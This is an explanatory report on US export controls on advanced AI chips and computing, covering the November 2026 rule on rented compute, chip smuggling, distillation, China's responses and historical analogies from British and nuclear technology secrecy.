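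Before it gives up its own programme, the other country also has to trust that the leader will keep sharing. Sharing is therefore unlikely to keep China out of the AI race. China has already paid much of the cost of entering, and its government does not want to depend on the United States. Sharing is more likely to work with a middle-sized ally that is still deciding whether to build its own frontier model.

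Eaton and Kortum (2006), in *Innovation, Diffusion, and Trade*, found a similar effect in a model of whole economies. When technology spreads faster, research moves towards the country that does it better, as long as trade barriers are not too high. That country's relative wage rises, and it can even end up with a larger share of the world's technologies to itself. Krugman's formula predicts the opposite because Krugman did not let the follower choose between doing research and using another country's.

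### When copying is easy

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems in the American government, think the right strategy depends partly on how easily others can copy a breakthrough. In their Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they also consider whether AI will progress to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. The possible answers to these three questions combine to give eight "worlds".

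If copying is hard, superintelligence is possible and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as the government can enforce them, and protect weights and data centres against theft. If copying is hard but progress is limited, they would keep the controls but avoid obstructing American sales to other countries.

If copying is easy and progress is limited, they expect secrecy to achieve little. No country can keep a breakthrough to itself for long, so the United States should focus on spreading its systems worldwide, perhaps by publishing or widely licensing safe versions. If copying is easy and superintelligence is possible, they would look at why copying is easy. Chip controls are almost useless if China can make good chips itself, but can still delay China if it keeps up through distillation or theft.

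Easy copying also makes investors less willing to fund a breakthrough, because competitors can soon sell the same thing for less. This effect favours restriction. Sullivan and Feldman describe American export controls as an implicit subsidy to American AI firms, because they hold back the firms' strongest competitors and attract private capital. That capital could offset some of the research money that chipmakers lose with their Chinese sales, although it goes to different companies.

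Gan's result also complicates the advice to restrict less when copying is easy. The more of the follower's progress comes from copying, the more time the leader gains by slowing that copying by a given percentage. Easy copying is therefore a good reason to give up on restriction only if the government cannot make copying much harder. A government can do little to stop a follower from copying a published method, but it may be able to limit the use of thousands of fake accounts to collect a model's answers.

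### Britain's bans on artisans and machinery

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial skills at home. In 1719 Parliament banned the recruitment of skilled workers for foreign workshops. Artisans who went abroad and refused to return could lose their property and their nationality. Later laws banned exports of tools and machines, including, from 1774, those for making cotton cloth.

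Technology still got out despite the bans, mostly through skilled people who emigrated. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run a cotton mill in Derbyshire, left for the United States in 1789 with the designs memorized. By the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running on water power in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building textile machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his family's firm became one of Europe's great engineering companies. Smugglers also took machines apart and shipped the pieces under false names.

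Slater's mill opened about nineteen years after Richard Arkwright's at Cromford, whose methods it copied. This was a long lead by the standards of AI, but the law was only partly responsible for it. War and cheap British cloth also discouraged American manufacturers, and few people outside Britain could build or repair such machines. This shortage of mechanics probably protected Britain more than customs enforcement did, but it lasted only until enough mechanics had emigrated and trained others.

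British cotton manufacturers liked the ban on exporting machines because it kept the machines from their foreign competitors, but British machine makers lost orders. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824, and the government soon began to license exports of some machines. By then Belgian, French and American workshops were making their own, so British engineers lost sales under the remaining ban, often to foreign machine makers. Parliament repealed it in 1843. British firms went on to equip cotton mills around the world, including some mills that later took customers from Lancashire.

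### American nuclear secrecy after 1946

The United States restricted nuclear technology much more severely. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made it a crime to pass on secret information about nuclear weapons and ended cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs.

The Soviet Union nevertheless tested a bomb in August 1949. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet agents the design of the American plutonium bomb before the law was passed, which probably saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb without him, and finding enough uranium was at least as great an obstacle as the design.

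Secrecy also delayed an ally without preventing it from becoming a nuclear power. Britain had to repeat work that the United States had already done, and tested its own bomb in 1952. The two countries resumed full cooperation in 1958, twelve years after the law was passed, once Britain had shown that it could also build a hydrogen bomb.

Controlling materials did more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons than keeping designs secret. A country can learn the principles of a bomb from books, but it needs large, expensive plants to produce enriched uranium or plutonium, and other governments can often detect the plants or refuse to supply their parts. Advanced chips are more like these materials than like a bomb design. However, nuclear weapons had no mass commercial market, so restricting AI chips costs the leader far more in lost trade.

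From 1953, under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the United States also offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made a similar exchange a general rule. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more could build them. American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany probably did more to keep the number low than access to reactors did.

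Sharing also helped at least one country to build a bomb. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, which made civilian nuclear power more attractive to India. India then used plutonium from the reactor in the nuclear device it tested in 1974.

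## American controls on chips, computing and models

The United States tries to protect its lead in AI mainly by controlling chips, because chips are easy to count and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and ASML supplies the lithography machines needed to make them. Training methods and model weights are harder to control because they fit on a few pages or a few hard drives.

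American controls also reach chips that never enter the United States. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, the US government claims authority over certain foreign goods if their makers used American technology. Advanced chip factories everywhere rely on American equipment or design software, so TSMC may need an American licence to ship a chip from Taiwan to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and grants the licences. A licence requirement can be anything from a formality to an effective ban, depending on how BIS reviews applications. It may approve most of them, decide case by case, or start from a *presumption of denial*, under which it refuses almost all of them.

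### Chips designed around the rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences to export advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them and computers that contain them to China. A chip needed a licence only if it was both fast at calculating and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its best chips but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

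BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed a year later. BIS now judged chips by their processing performance and their performance per square millimetre, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose processing performance score of 2,368 was just under one of the new limits, 2,400. The H20 had 15 per cent of the processing performance of Nvidia's H100 but faster memory. It was therefore poor for training models and fairly good for running them, which depends more on memory.

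The 2023 revision also dealt with purchases through other countries. It required licences for sales to about 40 countries and to any company headquartered in China, wherever that company operated.

More gaps appeared in manufacturing. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. In autumn 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) told chip factories how to check their customers. A factory must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless it has good evidence otherwise.

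### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that 18 allies and partners could buy freely. Customers in most other countries could buy about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, which no export control had covered before.

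Chipmakers and several partners of the United States protested the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took eighteen months. During that time it was unclear how much of the older system of controls still applied, since the rule had rewritten parts of it.

On 31 May 2026 BIS (2026) issued guidance that a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia needed a licence to buy advanced chips, a point that had been in doubt. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), the requirement had been in force since November 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the previous year as an opening that the administration had created, and notes that nobody knows how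 many chips passed through it. Both accounts can be right, because a rule does little to stop exporters who believe it no longer applies. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had.

### Selling the H200 to China

The Trump administration tightened some rules and relaxed others. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, agreed to let them resume that summer, and then decided to allow sales of the H200, a much better chip. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and more memory, but less than a third of the processing performance of Nvidia's newer B300.

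BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision into effect in January. For chips of this class, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that production for China will not take factory capacity from them. The Chinese buyer must have adequate security and must screen its customers so that it does not give others remote access to the chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Shipments to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States.

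Exports under this policy were reportedly still "minimal" in July 2026. The Chinese government had discouraged companies from buying the chips. The policy had therefore added little to China's compute by then. It had also done little to keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips, which was one of the arguments for it.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Chinese companies that cannot buy American AI chips may still be able to rent them. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres built to sell computing to Chinese companies. Such rentals seemed legal, because BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export if the provider shipped no goods, software or technology to the user.

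On 16 November 2026 the government released BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which calls AI "Super Intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. It is an *interim final rule*, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. It came into force on 19 November, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

The new rule's main provision requires anyone who knowingly sends advanced chips to certain data centres outside the United States to have a licence. It covers data centres that give companies from Macau, or from 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, access to more than 12 million units of *aggregate total processing performance*. BIS will decide on licence applications case by case.

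The duty to check customers extends beyond the first buyer. A chip seller has to obtain evidence of how the data centre screens its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt.

The rule also applies after the chips arrive. If a Thai data centre buys 2,000 H100s for local hospitals and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI laboratory, it needs a licence for the new use, even though the original sale was lawful. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

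*Commercial recommender systems*, which rank or suggest products and content, are exempt. A Chinese social network can rent any number of chips to choose which videos people see, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement and the network doesn't use the chips for anything else, such as generating videos.

### What 12 million units amounts to

A chip's *total processing performance* (TPP) combines how many calculations it can do with how detailed the numbers are. The formula is

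TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*,

where *M* is the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, and *b* is the number of bits in each number. The 2 appears because multiplying and adding count as two operations. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. It does half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same result.

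Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips in a data centre. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit of 12 million. National Law Review makes the same calculation for newer chips.

| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a small amount of compute by the standards of the leading laboratories, which use many tens of thousands of chips, but it is enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. A cluster of 758 chips of the same speed would take about five months to do the same training.

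BIS adds up the computing that all restricted companies receive at one data centre, and it counts *linked data centres*, which share work as a single system, as one data centre. A Chinese laboratory could try to stay within the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres. It could not easily train one large model on these 7,000 chips, because they would need to exchange data constantly. If the operators linked the sites, the limit would apply to all ten together. The laboratory could still use the separate sites to answer customers' questions, or to produce training data by having models attempt problems and keeping the good answers. The rule is therefore likely to restrict large training runs more than other uses.

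The limit does not depend on a chip's memory, and neither did the 2023 revision, which left room for the H20. Data centres that want to serve Chinese customers without a licence therefore have a reason to choose chips with fast memory and modest processing performance.

### Third countries and foreign factories

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates need licences, except in deals between preapproved companies.

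An American cloud company can still fill a data centre in Malaysia with advanced AI chips without a licence. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the company is not exempt from the limit on renting to Chinese firms. It could probably rent those firms the same chips in Texas, because the rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported.

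BIS also tightened the checks on factories that make chips for others. A Chinese company could otherwise design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that when an advanced chip's designer comes from a restricted country, factories now have fewer ways to show that the chip falls outside the controls. The checks also burden some friendly countries, and Holland & Knight notes that designers based in Israel cannot qualify for one of the two kinds of approved status.

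### Doubts about the government's authority

The US government may not have the power to restrict rented computing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports of goods, software and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to cover remote use. Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, but it has not become law. A data centre operator could challenge the rule by arguing that BIS would not have supported the bill if it already had the power.

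BIS tries to avoid the problem by regulating the chips. It treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer of the hardware, which it has the power to license. This interpretation seems plausible when a data centre buys new chips for a Chinese customer, but it is harder to defend when the chips have been in the same building for two years and only the customer changes.

BIS also claims that some of the old rentals were already illegal. The 2023 revision required a licence for chips "for" a Chinese company, and BIS now interprets this to include chips in a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026) call its claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".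 Many operators had relied on BIS's advice that selling computing was not an export.

The government itself may also have been divided over the rule. The announcement by BIS (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split over whether to issue it. If BIS had doubts about the rule, it may use its discretion under case-by-case review to grant licences generously.

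### Models, weights and distillation

The United States controls models much less than chips. The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, so no export rule now applies specifically to weights. Stealing them is still a crime under trade secret law. But an American company would not need a licence under the repealed control to publish its best model for anyone to download, including Chinese laboratories.

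Preventing distillation is also mostly up to the companies. The White House memo of April 2026 and the security agencies' September report contain accusations and advice but no prohibitions. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and their terms forbid customers from using the models' answers to train competing models. Anthropic also refuses to serve companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. The companies enforce these policies by closing accounts, which works poorly against customers who use false names or buy access through intermediaries.

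| Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips going to China | Binding since October 2022 |
| Licences for chips used in large rentals to Chinese firms | Binding since 19 November 2026, with doubts about legal authority |
| Licences for exporting closed model weights | Never enforced and now repealed |
| Remote Access Security Act | Proposal that has passed only the House |
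| Sanctions on laboratories for distillation | Proposal |
| Refusing Chinese customers and closing suspicious accounts | Company policy |

Chip controls make distillation harder but also more attractive, because distillation saves compute. Tighter controls without better protection of models could therefore lead Chinese laboratories to copy more models.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company in a third country and then send them on to China, often with false documents. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024. The range is wide because people outside the trade can see little of it. The middle estimate was 140,000, about 185 times the number of H100s that a data centre can rent to Chinese firms without a licence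 under the November rule.

The largest known case of suspected chip smuggling involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and adds that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nobody has established that Megaspeed smuggled anything, but a hypothetical calculation illustrates the possible scale. At an invented but plausible price of $40,000 a chip, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. If a tenth of them reached China, that would be 30,000.

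American politicians are also asking how officials handled the matter. The day after the November rule took effect, EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats were seeking records of the investigation.

Megaspeed illustrates why BIS now controls both chip rental and exports to the five countries. If a company in Southeast Asia owns thousands of chips and has Chinese customers, an inspector who finds every chip in its rack can rule out smuggling, but the company may still be renting the chips to those customers. If BIS restricted only rental, the company would have more reason to smuggle the chips into China. Requiring licences for exports to the five countries lets BIS examine the buyer before the chips leave.

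### Have the controls reduced China's compute?

American controls have almost certainly reduced China's access to advanced chips. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and other restricted destinations had provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. In the next quarter, after the revised controls took effect, their share fell to a mid-single-digit percentage. Sales partly recovered with the H20, but that chip had far less processing performance than the chips it replaced. Chip smuggling is also evidence that the controls restrict supply, because people would not risk prison to obtain chips they could buy freely.

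The size of the reduction is harder to estimate. Of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, the United States has received 72 per cent and China about 10. If China had received 20 per cent, in line with its earlier share of Nvidia's sales, and everyone else's share had shrunk in proportion, the United States would have received 64 per cent. Its advantage over China would have been about three to one instead of seven to one. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the controls, since American firms have increased their spending enormously and Chinese firms might not have kept pace even if they could have bought any chip.

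The controls have not stopped China's compute from growing. If the compute added worldwide doubles every year, a country that always receives 10 per cent of that new compute also doubles its additions every year, although it remains far behind.

Rented computing makes the American advantage smaller than these figures suggest. If Chinese firms rent a fifth of their supply abroad, as ChinaTalk estimates, the advantage is just under six to one, and ending all such rentals would raise it to about seven. Losing a fifth of its compute would slow a Chinese laboratory's research by about 11 per cent, under Gan's rule that a laboratory needs four times the compute to double its research speed. That would add roughly 0.6 months in the earlier example with a 12-month catch-up time. The effect could be larger, because the rented chips are probably among the best that Chinese firms can use, or smaller,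 because BIS may grant licences and Chinese firms may find other chips.

### Slowed or stopped

Supporters can argue that the controls have never been properly tested. Chinese firms could legally buy H800s for a year and H20s after that, and could rent better chips abroad until November 2026. Even with those gaps, they ended up with a fraction of America's compute. The effects should also increase with time, because a chip bought in 2023 falls further behind with each new generation. If AI soon takes over much of AI research, a country that is short of chips could fall behind very quickly.

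Opponents of the controls can point to the performance of Chinese models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leading American models in October 2026, about the same as the average Chinese lag from 2023 to 2025. These figures come from different tests, but they give no sign that four years of controls have lengthened the American lead. DeepSeek built V3 with chips that the first controls had deliberately left on sale, and it achieved a great deal by using them efficiently. The controls also cost American companies sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, told the government that 75 per cent of American semiconductor sales are overseas and help pay for research (SIA (2024)). The association has an interest in selling more chips. Its figure also covers all chips and all foreign markets, so the loss from restricting AI chips to China is much smaller.

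The opponents are right that the American lead in models has not clearly grown, but the controls may still have worked, because Chinese laboratories might otherwise have used the extra chips to catch up. There is much stronger evidence that the controls have slowed the growth of China's compute than that they have slowed the progress of its models, because Chinese laboratories can make up for some of the missing chips with better methods and copying. The November rule could provide a better test. If rented chips have been important to Chinese laboratories, and BIS refuses most licences, Chinese models released in late 2027 should be further behind American models than those released in 2026 were.

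## How China and third countries respond to restriction

China has responded to American controls by building up its own chip industry and by restricting exports of minerals that other countries need. Its AI firms also publish most of their models, which wins them users they could not serve with their own chips. Countries that trade with both sides have tried to profit from the dispute without being shut out by either.

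### Replacing foreign chips

China was subsidising chipmaking long before 2022. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives an estimate of $150 billion in public money since 2014, almost three times what the American CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised. China wanted its factories to supply 70 per cent of the chips used in the country by the end of 2025, but they supplied only about 30 per cent.

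Many customers avoided Chinese products because subsidies did not make them as good as foreign ones. The government now guarantees some demand for them. According to TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, chipmakers must buy more than half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. The target for older types of chip should rise to about 70 per cent by 2027. The government has also reportedly told telecom companies to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and it is considering a cap on imports of advanced AI chips.

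The controls gave customers their own reason to buy Chinese equipment. Suppose a foreign machine would earn a factory $10 million more than a Chinese one, but the factory would lose $50 million if Washington cut off spare parts. The Chinese machine is the better choice if the owner thinks the chance of a cut-off is more than one in five.

Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market is growing quickly. CSIS cites a forecast of 50 per cent for 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives a much higher one. But market share exaggerates progress when imports are falling. If China bought 300,000 foreign chips and 100,000 Chinese ones, and controls cut the foreign number to 25,000, the Chinese share would rise from 25 to 80 per cent even if Chinese factories made no more chips than before.

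Output figures are more useful, though most come from the manufacturers. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which it compares to Nvidia's H20. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Each 950DT is about half as fast as an Nvidia H100, by the specifications Huawei published in 2025, so 160,000 of them would match roughly 80,000 H100s.

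Huawei cannot make enough of its AI chips to meet demand, and recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent. Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips more for running finished models. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei has moved its next chip forward from late 2027 to the first quarter, and expects each new generation to double computing power. Better designs will not help much if too few factories can make them.

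### Dependence on foreign machines

Chinese factories still get most of their equipment from abroad. Chinese toolmakers held 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. From 2020 to 2025, China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking tools from Japan and about $35 billion from the Netherlands, according to customs figures reported by Tom's Hardware.

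Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, are the hardest chipmaking tools for China to replace. ASML is allowed to sell China some of its older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, but not those that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns. The state-backed company Aishengna leads production of China's first advanced DUV machines. An analyst quoted by Euronext thinks American controls "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". But ASML spent two decades making its DUV machines faster and more reliable, and the Chinese machine is not yet competitive. Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine too, using parts from old ASML equipment, but China still has to learn how to produce such machines in quantity.

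China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 14 per cent in the second, according to TrendForce. The fall is weak evidence that Chinese chipmakers are switching to domestic machines, because they had stockpiled foreign ones for fear of new controls.

### Restricting exports in return

China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China controls exports of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence equipment.

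| Chinese measure | Introduced | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but sales still need a licence |
| Ban on sales of dual-use goods to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
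| Licences for five more rare earths, some processing technology and battery materials, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Announced October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Only some of these measures are a response to chip controls. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that many people saw the December 2024 ban as retaliation for new American chip rules. The April 2025 licence requirements followed President Trump's tariffs.

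The October 2025 measures would have had the widest reach. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that they applied to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules apply to foreign chips made with American technology. China suspended them for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal.

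A suspended ban is still useful as a threat, and it does less than an active one to encourage new mines elsewhere. China has reason to be careful about restricting exports. When it restricted rare earth exports in 2010, foreign industries that used the metals responded with a surge of innovation, according to research cited in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026).

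China has threatened further measures over the American distillation charges and over a 20 per cent tariff that Washington proposed in November 2026. It also limits the movement of people and companies, though less openly. In early 2025 the authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. In January 2026 the commerce ministry announced a review of whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese technology export rules.

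### Why a follower publishes its models

A firm that publishes its model's weights lets other companies sell access to the model. The firm loses less revenue by doing this if it is short of chips, because it could not have served all the customers itself. Suppose 10 million people would pay $100 a year to use a Chinese firm's model, but the firm has chips for only 2 million. If it keeps the weights secret, it earns $200 million a year. If it publishes them, competition cuts the price to $60, and the firm earns $120 million.

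The table compares this firm with a firm that has enough chips for everyone and one whose model is the best in the world, so people would pay $200 for it. All the numbers are invented.

| Position of the firm | Earnings if closed | Earnings if published | Cost of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, with chips for 2 million users | $200 million | $120 million | $80 million |
| Behind, with chips for 10 million users | $1,000 million | $600 million | $400 million |
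| Ahead, with chips for 2 million users | $400 million | $120 million | $280 million |

Publishing also benefits the Chinese firm. Outside developers find faults, build tools and adapt the model to new uses without being paid. Foreign companies can run the model on their own chips, including American ones that the firm cannot buy. Cheap alternatives push down the leader's prices and leave it less money for research. If these benefits are worth $150 million to the firm, it publishes only in the first case.

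*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) links China's open models to American controls and treats DeepSeek's efficient use of the H800 as an adjustment to those controls. But a chip shortage cannot be the only reason to publish models, since Meta had plenty of chips and still published its own while it was behind OpenAI.

Export controls also cannot restrict published models. The United States once classed strong encryption as a munition, but knowledge of it spread through academic papers and open-source software (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The government had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000.

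Some Chinese firms have started to hold models back, as Alibaba did with its large Qwen 4 and Moonshot did for a time with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba can sell access through its large cloud business, so it has more to lose by publishing than a start-up with few chips. No Chinese firm leads the world yet, but if one did, or if China had enough chips, more Chinese firms would probably close their models. Foreign companies that had built products on those models could keep using the old versions but would have to pay for new ones.

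### Malaysia and the countries that make chip tools

The Netherlands and Japan make chipmaking machines that China needs, and the United States has pressed both to restrict sales. The Dutch government cancelled a licence to export an EUV machine to China in 2019, and both countries introduced wider controls in 2023. But their manufacturers also gained from the American restrictions.

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, measured this gain with monthly trade figures from 2017 to 2024. They compared exports to China of products under American controls with exports of other products and exports to other destinations. The controls reduced American chip exports to China by about 21 per cent. Other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66 per cent on average, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent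 for Japan.

Chinese factories probably made some of these purchases early because they expected the Dutch and Japanese controls. The figures also classify machines by where they were shipped from, not by who owns the company that made them, so machines that American toolmakers ship from their factories in Southeast Asia are not counted as American. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that in 2025 China imported more chipmaking equipment from Malaysia and Singapore than directly from the United States.

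Malaysia has more to gain from staying on good terms with both sides, since its data centres run on American chips and serve many Chinese customers. In July 2025, under American pressure over smuggling, it began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips. The permit rule was a concession to Washington that let the data centres keep operating.

Malaysia has also looked for alternatives. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The government had agreed that March to pay the British firm Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training, so that Malaysian companies could develop their own chips.

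Huawei is still interested in selling to Malaysia and Egypt. But one of its chairmen, Eric Xu, has ruled out large-scale exports for now because Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Malaysia therefore cannot credibly threaten to replace American chips with Chinese ones, which weakens its bargaining position.

### Does restriction speed up independence?

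Whether controls made China independent sooner depends on how quickly it would have become independent without them. Researchers have tried to estimate this by comparing investment before and after the controls, industries with and without controls, and firms that lost access to foreign goods with similar firms that did not.

The first two comparisons give little evidence that controls were the main cause. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that China called for self-sufficiency in chips in 2006 and set detailed targets for replacing foreign equipment in 2015. Research spending by China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, and the growth rate fell slightly after 2021. China also made some of its greatest progress in solar cells and electric cars, which US export controls did not cover. But chip equipment is much more complicated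 than solar equipment, so that progress does not show how Chinese toolmakers would have done without controls.

It is also unclear when American restrictions began to shape China's effort to replace American chip technology. In April 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from American chips, which alarmed Chinese leaders. The memory-chip maker YMTC began replacing its American equipment in 2019, with more than 800 people working on this full-time, although no significant controls yet applied to the company. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* quotes an American official who said that, on a scale of one to ten, China's effort was "already an eleven" before October 2022. Much of that effort could still have been a response to earlier controls, or to fear of later ones.

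The best evidence that controls encourage innovation comes from a 2007 American rule restricting exports to China of goods with military uses. The United States had proposed restricting 77 categories of goods in 2006 but dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the goods dropped from the list. The firms that had imported restricted goods increased their research spending by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent relative to the other firms. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies, though from a very low level.

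The comparison is careful but imperfect. American officials chose which goods to drop partly by their military importance, and China's own military build-up may have encouraged research on the goods they kept. Liu and colleagues also identified the suppliers from 2014 sales records, and some may have entered the business because of the controls, which would exaggerate the estimated effect. The study measures research by patents, which do not always lead to working products, and it does not establish whether the extra research made Chinese firms more productive.

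Research on the Entity List, which requires licences for exports to particular foreign organisations, gives mixed results. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that listed Chinese firms produced fewer and less important patents, and that the whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors. Albertson and colleagues estimate that listing also cut firms' revenue by 58 per cent and their workforce by 33 per cent, though it did not generally drive them out of business. Some of the lost business may have moved to related companies that the data do not show. Several other studies cited by Albertson and colleagues found that listed firms innovated more.

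These findings are partly compatible. A firm that loses its American partners and parts may do worse while its Chinese suppliers gain a new customer. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patents in fields that supply technology to the listed ones. The recent growth of Chinese toolmakers also fits this explanation, since years of subsidies before the controls had done little to increase their market share.

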